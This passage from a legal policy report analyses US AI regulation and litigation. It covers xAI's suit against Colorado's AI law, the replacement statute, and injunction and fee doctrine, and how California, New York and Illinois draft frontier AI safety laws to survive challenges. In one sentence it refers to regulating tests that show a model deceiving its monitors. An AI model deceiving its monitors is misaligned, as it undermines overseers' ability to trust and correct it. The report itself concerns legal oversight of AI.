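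Congress could copy this design for AI, but the agency would then depend on the Justice Department, which might decline to sue. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress could avoid this by letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. Companies may also become more willing to refuse to pay now that they know an FCC order has no immediate force.

### Presidential control of agencies

If lawmakers created an AI commission, they probably could not stop the president from firing its members over policy disagreements. The Supreme Court ruled out that protection for most agencies on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Donald Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, although a statute allowed removal only for specific causes. The Court held, six to three, that Congress may not limit the president's power in this way, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme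 Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). It overruled *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 precedent that had protected such commissioners.

The Federal Reserve may be an exception. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court let Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's board, stay in office while she fights her removal. An AI regulator that could order companies to change or withdraw models would be much more like the Federal Trade Commission than a central bank.

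*Slaughter* makes it easier for a new president to change how an agency enforces a statute, for example by ordering an AI commission to stop investigating incidents. *Loper Bright* makes it harder to change how the statute is interpreted, so the president could not make the commission adopt a reading of "catastrophic risk" that a court had already rejected.

### State agencies and state courts

*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, so it does not govern how state courts review state agencies. Some states have ended deference on their own, including Florida by constitutional amendment in 2018 and Ohio by a state supreme court decision in 2022. The three states with frontier AI laws still give agencies varying degrees of deference.

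New York courts defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a law when that reading depends on specialized knowledge or an understanding of how an industry works. When the question is only what ordinary words mean, the judge decides without deference, as the state's highest court explained in *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980). Courts would therefore be more likely to defer to the state's AI office, DIGIT, on a rule about which test results show that a model is deceiving its monitors than on a rule about who counts as a company's "affiliate".

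Illinois courts give substantial weight to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute that it administers, but are not bound by it. Under *Yamaha v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), California courts defer strongly to a rule that an agency made under a power to make law, if the rule is within that power and reasonably necessary. They give an agency's opinion about what a statute means only as much weight as its reasoning deserves, much as in *Skidmore*.

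A company that thinks DIGIT has misread the RAISE Act would usually have to sue in state court. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may not order state officials to obey their own state's law. A developer that also objected to a DIGIT rule on free speech grounds might therefore have to bring two lawsuits, one in state court and one in federal court. The usual deadline for challenging an agency's action in New York state court is only four months.

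## How lawsuits weaken rules without a final ruling

A company can escape much of a law without any court deciding whether the law is valid. A judge may block the law early in a case that then lasts for years. The state may agree not to enforce the law in the meantime, or the legislature may replace it. In Colorado, the state agreed not to enforce its law and the legislature replaced it, both within five weeks of a single lawsuit.

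### Colorado's 2024 law and its delays

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 (SB 24-205) was the first broad state law on AI, though not a frontier safety law. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about people's jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance or health care. Developers and users ("deployers") of these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability. It exempted the use of AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

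Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation. Within weeks, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the senator who introduced the bill said they wanted to revise it. News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* lists four other leading Colorado Democrats who shared these concerns, including US Senator Michael Bennet. In May 2025 the group asked the legislature to delay the law until January 2027.

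Colorado legislators tried and failed to amend the state's AI law in 2025, as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts. In a special session that August, they only delayed its start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The same month, Attorney General Phil Weiser called the law "really problematic."

### xAI's six claims

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, 82 days before the law was due to take effect. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six claims:

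1. The duty to prevent discrimination violates the First Amendment because it would force xAI to change Grok's answers to fit Colorado's views.
2. The required disclosures compel speech.
3. The law regulates business that takes place entirely outside Colorado.
4. The law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.
5. The law is too vague to follow.
6. The law violates the Equal Protection Clause by permitting some kinds of discrimination and forbidding others.

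The second claim was stronger than xAI's similar claim against California's training data law. Colorado wanted developers to explain how they tested for discrimination and reduced the risk of it, using the state's own definition of a disputed term. The Ninth Circuit blocked a similar reporting requirement for social media companies in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, although its rulings do not bind courts in Colorado. xAI also argued that the state could test the models itself and publish the results. A challenger could make the same argument against a frontier safety law, but a state can't easily test a model that a company uses only internally.

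The third claim also had some force, because the law protected Colorado residents wherever they were. xAI gave the example of a Colorado resident who visits an out-of-state clinic that uses Grok for a medical decision. It cited *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law that covered sales of precious metals to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

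xAI's vagueness claim was stronger for some terms than for others. xAI asked whether "historical discrimination" included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century, which the statute did not specify. But it also objected to "reasonable care", a term courts have applied in negligence cases for generations.

### The equal protection claim

The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on April 24. This was its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department relied only on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, under which courts apply strict scrutiny when a state classifies people by race.

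The first of two counts in the department's complaint, as Barnes & Thornburg describe it, was that Colorado's law compelled discrimination. If an employer's AI system recommends fewer applicants from one group, the developer might face liability based on statistics alone, even if nobody intended the result. To avoid that, the developer might adjust the system by race or sex. The department argued that because one applicant's gain in hiring is another's loss, the law pushed companies to discriminate against other applicants.

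The count raises the question of whether rules against unintended disparities violate equal protection, which the Supreme Court has not resolved. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the two might conflict. But federal employment law has contained such rules for decades, and in 2015 the Court held that the Fair Housing Act does too, while cautioning against remedies that amount to racial quotas. A ruling for the department could therefore have threatened much older civil rights laws. Colorado could also have pointed out that its definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, so developers might have faced few restrictions beyond those in existing law.

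The second count was that the exception for diversity authorized discrimination. Whether it did depends on what it means to expand a pool. An employer that uses AI to find more colleges at which to advertise expands its pool without rejecting anyone because of race. Using AI to favor applicants of one race when hiring goes beyond expanding the pool, and other civil rights laws would still apply. The exception was carelessly worded, but a court could have read it narrowly.

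The department's equal protection argument made it easier to join the case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government an unconditional right to intervene in an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important to the public. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the department's request the same day, and Weiser did not oppose it. The department would need another legal basis to join a suit against SB 53 that had no equal protection claim. An equal protection claim would also be hard to make against the frontier laws, because they do not require developers to consider anyone's race or sex.

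### What the April order did

On the day the department intervened, xAI and Weiser asked the court to pause the case. The department joined a revised version of their motion. Weiser told the court that he would not write rules until the legislative session ended and would not enforce the law until the rules were finished, according to StateScoop's *Colorado attorney general to delay enforcing AI law after xAI lawsuit* (2026).

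Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the motion on April 27. In the two-page *Minute Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, he applied the factors that Colorado's federal judges use when deciding whether to pause a lawsuit, and noted that nobody opposed the request. The order is not a preliminary injunction, and Chung did not consider whether xAI was likely to win or would suffer irreparable harm. A magistrate judge also can't decide a contested motion for an injunction unless the parties consent, and the docket shows that not all of them had. Many accounts still say that the court blocked the law, including the headline of McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), though the article itself describes an agreement.

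Chung more accurately called the order a stay, but it does more than suspend the deadlines in the case. It also bars Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's future motion for a preliminary injunction. The order covers SB 24-205 and any law enacted that session to replace it.

On its face, Chung's order protects every company the law covers. Many summaries suggest a narrower scope; *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The state apparently can't penalize violations from the protected period even after that period ends.

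### The replacement law

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 (SB 26-189) on May 1, four days after the order, and Polis signed it on May 14. It repealed the 2024 law, which had not yet taken effect. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The table draws mainly on McDermott and on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
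|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No new duty; existing civil rights laws still apply |
| Risk management | Deployers must run a risk program and assess each system's impact | None |
| Documents from developers to deployers | Uses, training data, limitations, tests for bias and steps to reduce it | Uses, categories of training data, limitations and instructions for human review |
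| Reports to the attorney general | Developers must report discrimination within 90 days of discovering it | None |
| Notice to the public | Companies must tell people whenever they are interacting with AI | Deployers must tell people when AI materially influences an important decision |
| After an unfavorable decision | Detailed explanation, correction of data and human review | Simpler explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review where commercially reasonable |
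| Enforcement | Up to $20,000 per violation | Same, but companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, until 2030 |

Colorado kept most of the rights of people who receive a bad decision but dropped most of the duties to prevent one. A rejected job applicant can still ask for a person to review the decision, but the employer no longer has to check whether its system unfairly rejects one group.

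The new law also removed the basis for several of xAI's claims. According to the National Law Review (2026), many of them are now moot, meaning the court no longer has a live dispute to decide. Almost nothing challenged in the first and sixth claims remains in the law, which is a particular problem for the Justice Department because it made no other claim. xAI could still object to the documents it must give deployers, but a court would probably treat them as commercial speech because they describe a product to the businesses using it. The commerce claim is weaker but not gone, since the new law still protects Colorado residents without clearly requiring that the decision be made in the state.

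The lawsuit remains open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* shows that by November 16, 2026, xAI had filed neither an amended complaint nor a motion for a preliminary injunction. The only activity since April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October. Davis Wright Tremaine expected the motion by June 11, 28 days after the new law's signing, but under the order the 28 days appear to run from the final adoption of the attorney general's rules.

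Those rules are due before January 1, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Weiser's office held a hearing on a draft on October 26. If it adopted final rules on December 20, xAI would have until January 17 to file. If the judge then ruled on April 1, companies would be safe from penalties for anything they did before mid-April, three and a half months after Colorado's new law took effect.

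### How much the lawsuit caused

*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) says Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement "likely in response" to the lawsuit, the federal intervention and President Donald Trump's opposition to state AI laws, although the sequence of events makes the lawsuit look decisive.

But the new law's main ideas predated the lawsuit. In March, Polis had released a working group's proposal to rely on notices instead of bias audits and detailed plans for reducing risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The proposal also divided liability between developers and deployers, as the new law does. Even without xAI's lawsuit, legislators had a strong reason to act by mid-May, because their session was ending and the old law would take effect in June. Representative Brianna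 Titone, who had sponsored the 2024 law, told Bloomberg Government that such late action was "par for the course" and predicted a rewrite.

The suit probably mattered more to the bargaining. Before April 27, legislators who wanted to keep the duty to prevent discrimination could threaten to block a rewrite and let the 2024 law take effect. After the order, blocking a rewrite would have left them with a law that nobody could enforce for months. That weakened their position just as the final negotiations began, though no published account shows that it changed any legislator's vote.

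The lawsuit clearly caused the enforcement pause and may have made the rewrite of the law more certain, but it had little visible effect on what the rewrite said. A similar suit against the frontier laws would be less likely to produce the same result, because Weiser had wanted his state's law changed for almost two years, while California's attorney general is fighting xAI over AB 2013 and New York's has set up a team to enforce the RAISE Act.

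### Injunctions that last for years

When a state does fight, an early injunction can keep its law out of force for years. Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act in 1998 to keep commercial websites from showing harmful material to minors, and a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction in February 1999. The case went to the Supreme Court twice. In its 2004 decision, *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the Court noted that the trial judge's findings about internet technology were already more than five years old. The trial judge did not issue a final ruling until March 2007, and the government never enforced the law.

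A delay that long would weaken a frontier AI law even more, because many of its duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release, apply to a particular model. If an injunction against SB 53 lasted three years, developers could release several generations of models without those reports, and a ruling for California might come after developers had withdrawn the models.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, is the most active user of preliminary injunctions against state technology laws. From June 2021 to the end of 2025, it persuaded federal trial judges to block all or part of at least one law in each of ten states: Arkansas, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, Mississippi, Ohio, Texas and Utah. Most of these injunctions were preliminary, but a few were permanent. The table shows what happened to some of them.

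| Law | First injunction | What had happened by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, content moderation | June 2021 | The Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 without deciding whether the law was valid |
| Texas, content moderation | December 2021 | An appeals court reversed the injunction in 2022; the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2024 |
| Arkansas, age checks for social media | August 2023 | The trial judge made the injunction permanent in March 2025 |
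| California, design of services for children | September 2023 | An appeals court removed most of the injunction in 2024; the trial judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025 |
| Ohio, parental consent for social media | February 2024 | The trial judge made the injunction permanent in April 2025 |
| Mississippi, age checks for social media | July 2024 | An appeals court threw out the injunction in April 2025 and suspended a second one in July |
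| Florida, social media accounts for children | June 2025 | An appeals court suspended the injunction in November 2025 |

NetChoice's record is therefore much better in trial courts than on appeal. But a state that wins on appeal has still lost time enforcing its law. Mississippi was eventually allowed to enforce its law, but only after injunctions had blocked it for most of a year. NetChoice's wins do not apply directly to frontier AI laws, because most of the blocked laws limited who could read or post lawful speech online, while the frontier laws mainly require companies to describe their own safety practices.

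### Legal costs and fee awards

A lawsuit also puts financial pressure on a state. Under section 1988 of the federal civil rights laws, a judge can make a state pay the legal fees of a "prevailing party" that sues state officials over a constitutional violation. A state that wins usually can't recover its own fees unless the suit was frivolous. xAI asked for fees in its Colorado complaint.

The Supreme Court reduced that pressure in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia had automatically suspended the licences of drivers who did not pay court fines. Drivers won a preliminary injunction in 2018, but the legislature repealed the law before trial and the judge dismissed the case as moot. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Virginia did not have to pay the drivers' legal fees because they had not prevailed. A preliminary injunction rests only on a prediction of who will win, and to recover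 fees a plaintiff needs lasting relief from a court based on the merits of its claim.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that governments could now defend a doubtful law until they lost an early ruling, then repeal it without paying the challengers' legal fees. If a judge blocked SB 53's risk-summary requirement, for example, California could avoid fees by repealing it before a final judgment. The same rule makes it hard for xAI to recover fees for its claims against Colorado's 2024 law, because Chung did not rule on any of them.

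States sometimes pay a challenger's legal fees even without a final ruling. After the Ninth Circuit's preliminary ruling in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, California settled in February 2025, giving up the disputed reporting requirements and agreeing to pay about $345,000 of the company's legal fees. That is a small sum for a state of California's size, but lawsuits may burden a state more by taking up the time of government lawyers who understand both AI and the First Amendment and could otherwise be enforcing the law.

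Fee awards matter even less to the companies that the frontier laws regulate most heavily, because a developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford a lawsuit without recovering its fees. *Lackey* is a bigger obstacle for small companies and nonprofits, which may need the prospect of a fee award to find a lawyer.

### Limits on blocking a law early

Since *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, appeals courts have been stricter about facial challenges. The Ninth Circuit lifted most of the injunction against California's children's law because the trial judge had not examined the law's full range of applications. The Fifth Circuit threw out the first Mississippi injunction for a similar reason. A developer challenging a whole frontier law would face the same problem.

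An as-applied challenge avoids that problem but requires evidence about each company, which can be hard for a trade association to provide. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice could not bring as-applied claims for its members against California's limits on personalized feeds, because those claims depended on how each company's algorithm worked. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a claim that risk summaries reveal trade secrets, since each developer runs different tests.

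Judges can also refuse an injunction to a party that will probably win. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check law while NetChoice's case continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, but that NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favored it.

Courts can also refuse a preliminary injunction because the challenger waited too long, as the Minnesota trial court did with xAI. In *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking a preliminary injunction must generally show reasonable diligence. In Colorado, xAI waited almost two years after the law was signed to challenge it, though legislators were trying to change the law for much of that time. Weiser could have raised the delay if he had opposed an injunction.

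If one company wins an injunction against a law, other companies may still have to follow it because of the limit set in *Trump v. CASA*. Three federal judges had issued nationwide blocks on Trump's order denying automatic citizenship to some children born in the United States. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that Congress had not given federal courts the power to issue such universal injunctions, though an order that gives the plaintiffs complete relief may incidentally help other people.

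The Court left class actions available, but a class must be too large for its members to sue individually, and judges often look for around 40 members, far more than the number of large frontier developers. The developers could still sue one by one, and after the first victory the others would probably win quickly. *CASA* therefore only delays the defeat of a law that judges think is invalid.

The decision does not stop a state from agreeing to broader relief. Chung's order in Colorado seems to protect companies that never sued, which he probably could not have done if Weiser had objected. An attorney general can limit the effect of an agreed pause by insisting that it cover only the plaintiff and end on a fixed date.

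### Why some developers may prefer not to sue

Suing over a disclosure rule can damage a developer's reputation as well as incur legal fees. To show that a disclosure would harm it, the company may have to hand over internal documents and let the state question its employees under oath. If this reveals the safety team's private doubts about a model, it could damage the company's reputation far more than the summary it was trying not to publish. Customers and employees might also ask why a company that calls safety a priority is suing to keep safety information private.

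Companies that challenge disclosure rules risk an appeals court ruling that safety frameworks are ordinary commercial disclosures, which would bind every trial judge in the circuit and encourage other states to require more. Even if the companies won and judges struck down disclosure duties as compelled speech, a legislature might turn to rules on conduct, such as mandatory safeguards, which are harder to attack under the First Amendment and more expensive to follow.

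Companies can often get much of what they want from the agency writing the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado had already made several changes that businesses had requested. Attorney General Weiser's office had also said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Companies didn't have to prove anything in court to get that promise, but an attorney general can abandon an informal promise at any time, so the Chamber wanted a binding grace period of at least a year.

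A developer can also let another company take the risk of suing. If xAI won a broad ruling against California, its competitors could use the precedent. Or a developer could wait, since it can raise most of the same constitutional arguments as a defense if an attorney general seeks a penalty. A company with billions of dollars in revenue may be willing to risk a $1 million fine to see first how the state enforces the law.

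## Drafting AI safety laws to survive a challenge

Legislators can draft a law so that companies have fewer grounds to challenge it and a court strikes down less of it if a challenge succeeds. California, New York and Illinois all included clauses in their frontier AI laws that serve this purpose. The table's quotations from SB 53 come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation.

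| Clause | Words in SB 53 | Legal ground it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Severability | Invalidity "shall not affect other provisions or applications" | Any ground, by limiting what the state loses |
| Redaction | Developers may remove what is "necessary to protect the frontier developer's trade secrets" | Takings; unduly burdensome disclosure |
| Confidential reports | Incident reports "are exempt from the California Public Records Act" | Compelled speech; takings |
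| Findings about harm | Concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" | Heightened First Amendment scrutiny; the *Pike* balancing test |
| Duties based on the developer's commitments | A penalty if a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" | Compelled speech; vagueness |
| Federal equivalence | A developer that meets a designated federal standard "shall be deemed in compliance" | Conflict preemption; duplicate burdens on interstate commerce |

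### How much the clauses help

A severability clause does not settle whether the rest of a law survives. California courts also ask whether the invalid part is separable in grammar, in function and in the legislature's intent. SB 53 does well on grammar because it requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, so a judge could delete the duty to publish and leave a working sentence. Intent is more debatable. The findings state an aim "to create more transparency", and a challenger could argue that the legislature would not have wanted to require a framework that stayed secret. California could respond that, according to the same finding, safety also depends on developers "taking due care".

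The redaction clause requires a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and to keep the original for five years. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the law should not require documents containing secrets at all. Requiring a developer to justify its redactions compels a little more speech, but without that requirement a company could black out most of a report unnoticed.

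California's constitution requires the legislature to justify new limits on public access to government records, so SB 53, which keeps incident reports secret, includes a finding that releasing them could "compromise the response to an incident". A company might argue, based on the Supreme Court's decision on charities' donor lists, that the state collects sensitive information it doesn't use. SB 53 weakens that argument by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to review every incident report developers submit and, from 2027, send the legislature and governor an anonymized annual summary.

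The most useful of SB 53's findings may be that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient", because it counters the argument that voluntary publication was already working. But a finding is only an assertion, and a court applying heightened scrutiny will want evidence. The California Assembly's privacy committee collected some in its September 2025 analysis of the bill, including a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The exercise is evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that publishing a safety framework reduces the danger.

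New York copied most of California's findings but left out the specific reference to hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Illinois's SB 315 has no findings, although another bill before the Illinois General Assembly included some modeled on California's. Without findings, Illinois's lawyers would have to build more of their case in court.

All three laws also define catastrophic risk to exclude risks from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form", unless the only other source is another AI model. This helps a state answer the argument that it is restricting knowledge anyone can find in a textbook.

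Letting developers write their own commitments makes it harder for them to argue that the state dictated their views or that they can't tell what the law requires. The states differ slightly in how much they ask for. California requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" each topic, while the amended RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate (2026), requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. New York's wording should produce fuller documents, but it also makes it easier for a company to argue that the law is unclear about how much detail is enough.

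California and New York let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's only for incident reporting, and New York still requires a copy of each report. Illinois's clause covers the whole Act, but only if the federal standard also requires independent audits. These clauses reduce the risk of conflicting duties but can't save a law that Congress expressly preempts. They may also create a small new preemption risk, because a developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates state law. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for breaking a federal registration rule for noncitizens because Congress had occupied that field, which it has not done for frontier AI.

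New York's RAISE Act has a limit that California's law lacks, applying only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, suggests in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* that this limit may help against legal challenges. It should, because it largely removes the interstate commerce claim of a developer with no connection to the state. MultiState has also suggested that matching laws in California and New York could be stronger against federal preemption (MultiState (2025)). That is less convincing, because Congress can preempt two identical laws as easily as one. Matching laws help more against the claim that states impose conflicting duties on a national market.

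### What California and New York dropped

California's first attempt at a frontier law was Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. Both bills were much more demanding than the current laws.

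| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Safeguards | Required, including the ability to shut a model down | Developer chooses | "Appropriate safeguards" required | Developer chooses |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat offenses | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

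SB 1047 would also have created a state board to oversee frontier models and required data centers to check whether customers intended to train one. The first version of the RAISE Act required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The final laws in California and New York do not require audits, although earlier drafts of both did. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, also required them. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, a date the Assembly committee chose to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but lawmakers removed the requirement before passing the bill.

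The published record suggests that policy disagreements and industry pressure contributed more to the veto of SB 1047 and the narrowing of SB 53 than fear of losing in court did. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quoted, Newsom complained that SB 1047 ignored smaller models and could give the public "a false sense of security", and he wanted rules based on more evidence. He did not argue that the state lacked the power to act, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". The committee explained that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", including by removing the audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million. In the letter it quoted, trade groups raised concerns about costs, penalties, security and trade secrets, but made no constitutional claim.

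New York offers slightly more support for the legal explanation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That phrase could express a legal concern about vagueness, but businesses often make the same complaint. She signed about a week after President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the threat of a lawsuit may have influenced her, though the timing alone doesn't show that it did.

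The choice of what to cut also suggests that court challenges were not the main concern. Audits and safeguards mostly regulate what a company does, and judges usually review such rules leniently. Both states kept the duties to publish, which raise the hardest First Amendment questions. A legislature worried mainly about lawsuits would more likely have kept the audits and made the reports confidential. The ban on risky releases is a partial exception because it could have stopped a developer from publishing its model's weights. A company could also have called "unreasonable risk" too vague, though that claim would be as weak as xAI's objection to "reasonable care" in Colorado.

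### LawAI's advice to legislators

The most direct drafting advice comes from Sokhansanj and Arnold, writing for the research group LawAI in June 2026. They suggest that legislators:

- ask companies for facts, not judgments
- connect disclosures to AI products and how companies develop or use them, especially where the information helps people evaluate a model
- avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue

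They think a requirement to list training data sources is easier to defend than a requirement to assess a model's possible bias. They also warn that if a court strikes down a badly written statute, the precedent may lead courts to strike down better laws later.

SB 53 follows the third suggestion fairly well but the first only in part, because requiring summaries of "assessments of catastrophic risks" encourages developers to state conclusions. A legislature could instead require a developer to publish the tests it ran for each capability threshold in its framework, the results, and whether they crossed the threshold. The developer could send its overall judgment to the state in confidence. That version would be safer in court, but outside researchers would no longer see the company's reasoning, which is often where they would find a mistake.

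The second suggestion is awkward for safety laws. SB 53's findings mention protecting consumers and aiding competition, but they contain little about how a buyer would use a risk summary. A few sentences about hospitals, banks or software companies using the summaries to choose between models would strengthen the argument that the summaries are commercial speech. Legislators can't use that argument for models that no customer can buy, so it makes sense that SB 53 keeps reports on internal use confidential.

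### Whether such a law requires too little

A law can survive every challenge and still do little. Under SB 53, a developer can publish a thin framework, follow it, report honestly that its model is dangerous, and release the model anyway. The committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. SB 53's maximum penalty is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Under SB 1047, the penalty for a first offense involving a $100 million training run could have reached $10 million.

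Supporters reply that disclosure makes later enforcement possible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that required transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and that it holds developers to their safety commitments. If a framework promises outside testing before every release and the transparency report shows that no outsiders took part, the attorney general can seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous.

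Disclosure can also support other lawsuits and future legislation. SB 53 does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so a person injured by a model could use the developer's published framework as evidence of what the company knew and what precautions it considered necessary. Incident reports could give legislators the evidence they need to pass a stricter law and defend it in court.

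This reply is persuasive only if the frameworks contain real commitments. Anthropic argued in its letter supporting SB 53 that, without the law, competition could push companies to "dial back" their safety programs. But the law still lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

### The Illinois audit as a test

Illinois's SB 315 shows how a state might add a stronger duty, an audit, without much more legal risk. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor doesn't certify that a model is safe, so neither the state nor the auditor has to define safety.

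The Illinois General Assembly also anticipated the trade secrets problem. The developer may limit the auditor to reading unredacted documents on the premises and impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". It may also redact the copy of the report that it sends to the state.

The audit requirement is weakest where it makes the developer publish a report that someone else wrote and that may criticize the developer. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that California could not make a utility include a critic's newsletter in its billing envelopes. Illinois would answer that an auditor reports on compliance instead of campaigning against the company, and that securities law has long made public companies publish their auditors' opinions. That argument works well for a finding that the developer skipped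 a promised test, but less well for the auditor's recommendations for improvement, which the report must also include. Illinois could have required the auditor to send the recommendations only to the attorney general. A court that objected to publishing them could strike the publication requirement and keep the audit.

A developer could also object that it cannot find a qualified auditor. The auditor must be independent, follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have experience with experts in frontier model safety. There may be few qualified firms by January 2028, two years earlier than California's abandoned start date. A developer that searched and found none would have a sympathetic as-applied case against a $1 million penalty. A clause extending the deadline when no qualified auditor is available would remove most of that risk.

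Illinois's audit requirement is most vulnerable to preemption by Congress. The FRONTIER Act would probably preempt it, and neither careful drafting nor the clause accepting an equivalent federal audit could prevent that.
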